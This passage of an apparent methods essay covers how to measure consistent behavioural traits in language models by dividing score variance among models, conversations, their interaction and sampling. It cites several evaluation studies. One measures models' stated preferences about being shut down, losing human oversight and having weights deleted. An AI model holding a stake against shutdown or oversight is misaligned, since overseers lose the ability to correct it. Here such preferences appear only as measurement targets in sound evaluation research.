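That conclusion goes further than the data. The figure of 0.3 appears to describe answers to single questions, while a trait score in one of the questionnaires averages about nine answers. If the answers shifted independently, the standard deviation of the trait score would be only about 0.1, though a new order could push several answers in the same direction. Whether 0.3 is large also depends on how much the models differ. If their average answers to a question have a standard deviation of 0.6, repeatability is 0.36/(0.36 + 0.09), or 0.80, but it falls to 0.31 if that standard deviation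 is 0.2. But the researchers varied the questionnaire and not the subject of the conversation, so a wider range of conversations might reveal larger shifts.

Even a neutral conversation can change a score, and repeating the test in separate runs without that conversation won't reveal the change. In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026), models played patients and filled in a symptom questionnaire. Over 50 separate runs, five of the six models had an average standard deviation of only 2–4% of their mean score. When the researchers added nine neutral exchanges to the conversation, scores rose in four of five models.

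### Studies that divide the variance

Research that separates all four parts is recent, and so far most of it varies the prompt instead of a whole conversation. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, asked 12 models for uses for a plastic bottle. They gave each model ten versions of the prompt and took 100 samples for each version. They scored the originality of the ideas and also counted them. The reliabilities in the last two rows follow from the published shares:

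| | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---:|---:|
| Model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Interaction | 12.1% | 10.8% |
| Sampling | 10.6% | 33.7% |
| Reliability for ranking: 100 samples from one prompt | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Reliability for ranking: one sample from each of ten prompts | 0.95 | 0.92 |

Ten samples spread over ten prompts would rank the models better than 100 samples from one prompt, even for the number of ideas, where sampling noise is large. The models also kept their rank fairly well across prompts, because differences between models accounted for much more of the variance than the interaction between model and prompt. However, these results are for creativity rather than temperament, and ten ways of asking about a bottle vary much less than ten real conversations.

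Hung's results are much less encouraging. In *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026), Hung asked eight models about 15 outcomes, such as being shut down or losing human oversight. The questions came in five formats, including a forced choice and a direct request for an exchange rate between outcomes, and Hung repeated each one five times. Hung wanted to measure each model's own pattern of preferences. The part of this pattern that held across formats made up 2.7% of the variance, while the part that changed with the format made up 18.6%.

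The reliability of a model's pattern averaged 0.35 across outcomes. Doubling the number of repeats would raise this average to only 0.38, but doubling the number of formats would raise it to 0.52. Reliability was 0.89 for human oversight and zero for four other outcomes, including the deletion of the model's weights.

This was a one-person project from a research sprint, and the main analysis covers only five models because the other three, including Claude, had no usable score on too many questions. The prompts were also single questions with no earlier conversation. Still, the result fits the worked example, since more repeats under the same conditions can't remove an interaction. The result probably differs from the creativity study's partly because Haase and colleagues scored every reply on the same scale, while Hung compared formats that may not measure quite the same thing.

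In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) had ten models rate more than 100,000 words on qualities such as arousal and morality, five times each. Their statistical model has the same four parts as the one above, with words in place of conversations. The interaction between model and word accounted for 16.9% of the variance on average, ranging from 4.8% for ratings of pleasantness to 34.0% for ratings of gender association.

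They regard this interaction as a model's true individuality, and its general tendency to give high or low ratings as response bias. The model-by-conversation design instead treats the general tendency as the trait. Their choice makes sense for ratings, because a model that rates every word as exciting may just tend to give high numbers. It makes less sense for behaviour, because a tester wants to know whether a model deceives users more often than others do in every kind of conversation. In questionnaires, items that score in opposite directions help separate response bias from the trait, because a habit of agreeing raises some item scores and lowers others.

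The analysis also needs a separate term for the interaction. *Measure what Matters* (2025) gave models assigned characters and asked how they would act in various scenarios. The scenario accounted for about 39% of the variance and the character for about 3.7%, but the analysis left their interaction in the residual. Readers can't tell whether the characters hardly differed or differed in ways that depended on the scenario.

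### When only one kind of conversation matters

A company that uses a model only to handle complaints may not care how it behaves in a discussion of poetry. The company is right to test the model on complaints, because the interaction is then part of what it wants to measure. Fifty samples from one transcript have a reliability of (0.2 + 0.3)/(0.2 + 0.3 + 0.004), or 0.99, for a claim about that exact transcript, but only 0.40 for a claim about conversations in general.

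The company will face thousands of different complaints. If 0.2 of the interaction variance comes from complaints as a category and 0.1 from the individual transcript, fifty samples from one complaint have a reliability of 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1 + 0.004), or about 0.79. Five samples from each of ten complaints have a reliability of 0.97. So even a narrow claim needs several transcripts, although fewer than a broad one.

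Testing a model in a narrow range of conversations can also make it look steadier than it is elsewhere. *Personality Expression Across Contexts* (2026) mentions earlier research in which models with assigned personalities were more consistent in structured tasks than in open-ended conversations. A good result from a scripted complaints form would therefore not justify using the same model as a companion.

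### Related models

The reliability calculation treats models as independent draws from a population, but many come from the same developer or share training data. *Semantic Variability of Replies Across LLMs* reports that replies from models in the GPT-5.4 family were more similar to each other than to replies from the older GPT-4o mini. Ten models from two families may therefore provide little more information about how models vary than two unrelated models would.

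Similarities within model families don't invalidate a ranking of the models tested, but they can make its reliability misleading. Suppose the model variance is 0.2, with 0.16 between families and 0.04 within them. With ten conversations and five samples from each, the reliability is 0.85 for the whole group. For ranking two models from the same family, it is only 0.04/(0.04 + 0.034), or about 0.54, if the interaction and sampling variances stay the same.

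A shared origin does not reliably predict whether two models have similar preferences. In Hung's study, Llama and Hermes have the same base weights and differ only in later training, yet their preferences correlated at 0.05. The preferences of GLM and Kimi, which come from different developers, correlated at 0.95. The low correlation between Llama and Hermes is weak evidence that later training matters more than base weights, because only 37% of Hermes's answers were usable and noise alone could have produced the result.

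Models from different families can also behave very alike. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) asked models to recommend an action in everyday situations. Even where people were almost evenly divided, models from different families agreed more than 83% of the time. On a task like this, reliability will be low even if every model is perfectly consistent, because the models differ so little, much like the repeatability of meal size in the calves.

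The analyst can add a family effect to the statistical model, or repeat the analysis with one language model from each family. More conversations with the same model don't help, because they all test a single individual.

### A single model

Repeatability is undefined when only one model is tested, because there are no other models to rank it against. The useful figures are the model's average score, how much its scores vary between conversations, and how much they vary between samples from the same conversation.

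With only one model, the analyst can't separate the conversation effect from the interaction, because there are no other models to compare it with. In the worked example, the two have a combined variance of 0.6, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.77 between conversations, compared with 0.45 between samples. The conversation averages will vary slightly more than 0.77 because they also contain sampling noise. With five samples per conversation, the analyst corrects for this by subtracting 0.2/5 from the variance of the averages.

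The uncertainty of the overall level again depends mainly on the number of conversations. With 50 samples from one conversation, the average has a standard error of about 0.78 as an estimate of the level over the whole range. That is about twelve times the standard error calculated from the variation within that conversation alone, which is √(0.2/50), or about 0.06. With five samples from each of ten conversations, the standard error for the whole range is about 0.25.

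*LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (2026) shows why researchers should report a measure of spread with an average. Over 50 conversations in the default condition, Claude's self-reported ADHD score averaged 17.9, with a standard deviation of 0.9. DeepSeek's averaged 7.9, with a standard deviation of 6.3 and a range from 0 to 17, so the average alone describes DeepSeek poorly. These conversations all had the same set-up, and scores could vary even more across different kinds of conversation.

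For safety, the worst conversations may matter more than the average. A model that behaves well in nine transcripts and encourages self-harm in the tenth could have an excellent average score. The report should give the score for each transcript as well as the average.

### Which animal methods carry over

Several methods from animal research work for language models with little or no change, and some work better than they do in animals. Methods that rely on the passage of time need the most adjustment.

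| Method used with animals | Use with language models |
|---|---|
| Testing every individual in the same state | Works directly with a shared transcript, but the score describes only that state |
| Randomising or balancing states | Works directly if the researcher draws the transcripts at random and gives every model the same ones |
| Recording the state and adjusting for it | Works if the researcher can see the whole input, including company instructions and stored notes |
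| Dividing the variance | Works directly, with the model as the individual |
| Testing individuals in several states | Works better, because identical copies remove the effects of test order |
| Letting an animal settle before the test | Needs changing: only a new chat or further turns can alter the state |
| Leaving a gap between tests | Needs changing: different transcripts replace different days, and autocorrelation runs over turns |
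| Retesting after months or years | Needs changing: the researcher compares versions of the model |

A mouse is still the same individual a year later, but a company can replace a model with a retrained one and keep the name. Whether the new version counts as the same individual is a matter of definition, so researchers should report the version and test date with each score.

The original transcripts make it easier to compare two versions of a model, because the new version can continue the same conversations. In the worked example, with ten transcripts and five samples from each, the difference between two versions has a standard error of about 0.09 from sampling noise. A difference of 0.3 would be good evidence that the model behaves differently in those ten conversations. To claim that its trait has changed over the whole range, the researcher must also allow for the interaction. If the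 two versions respond to particular conversations as differently as unrelated models do, the standard error rises to about 0.26, and a difference of 0.3 could easily come from the choice of transcripts.
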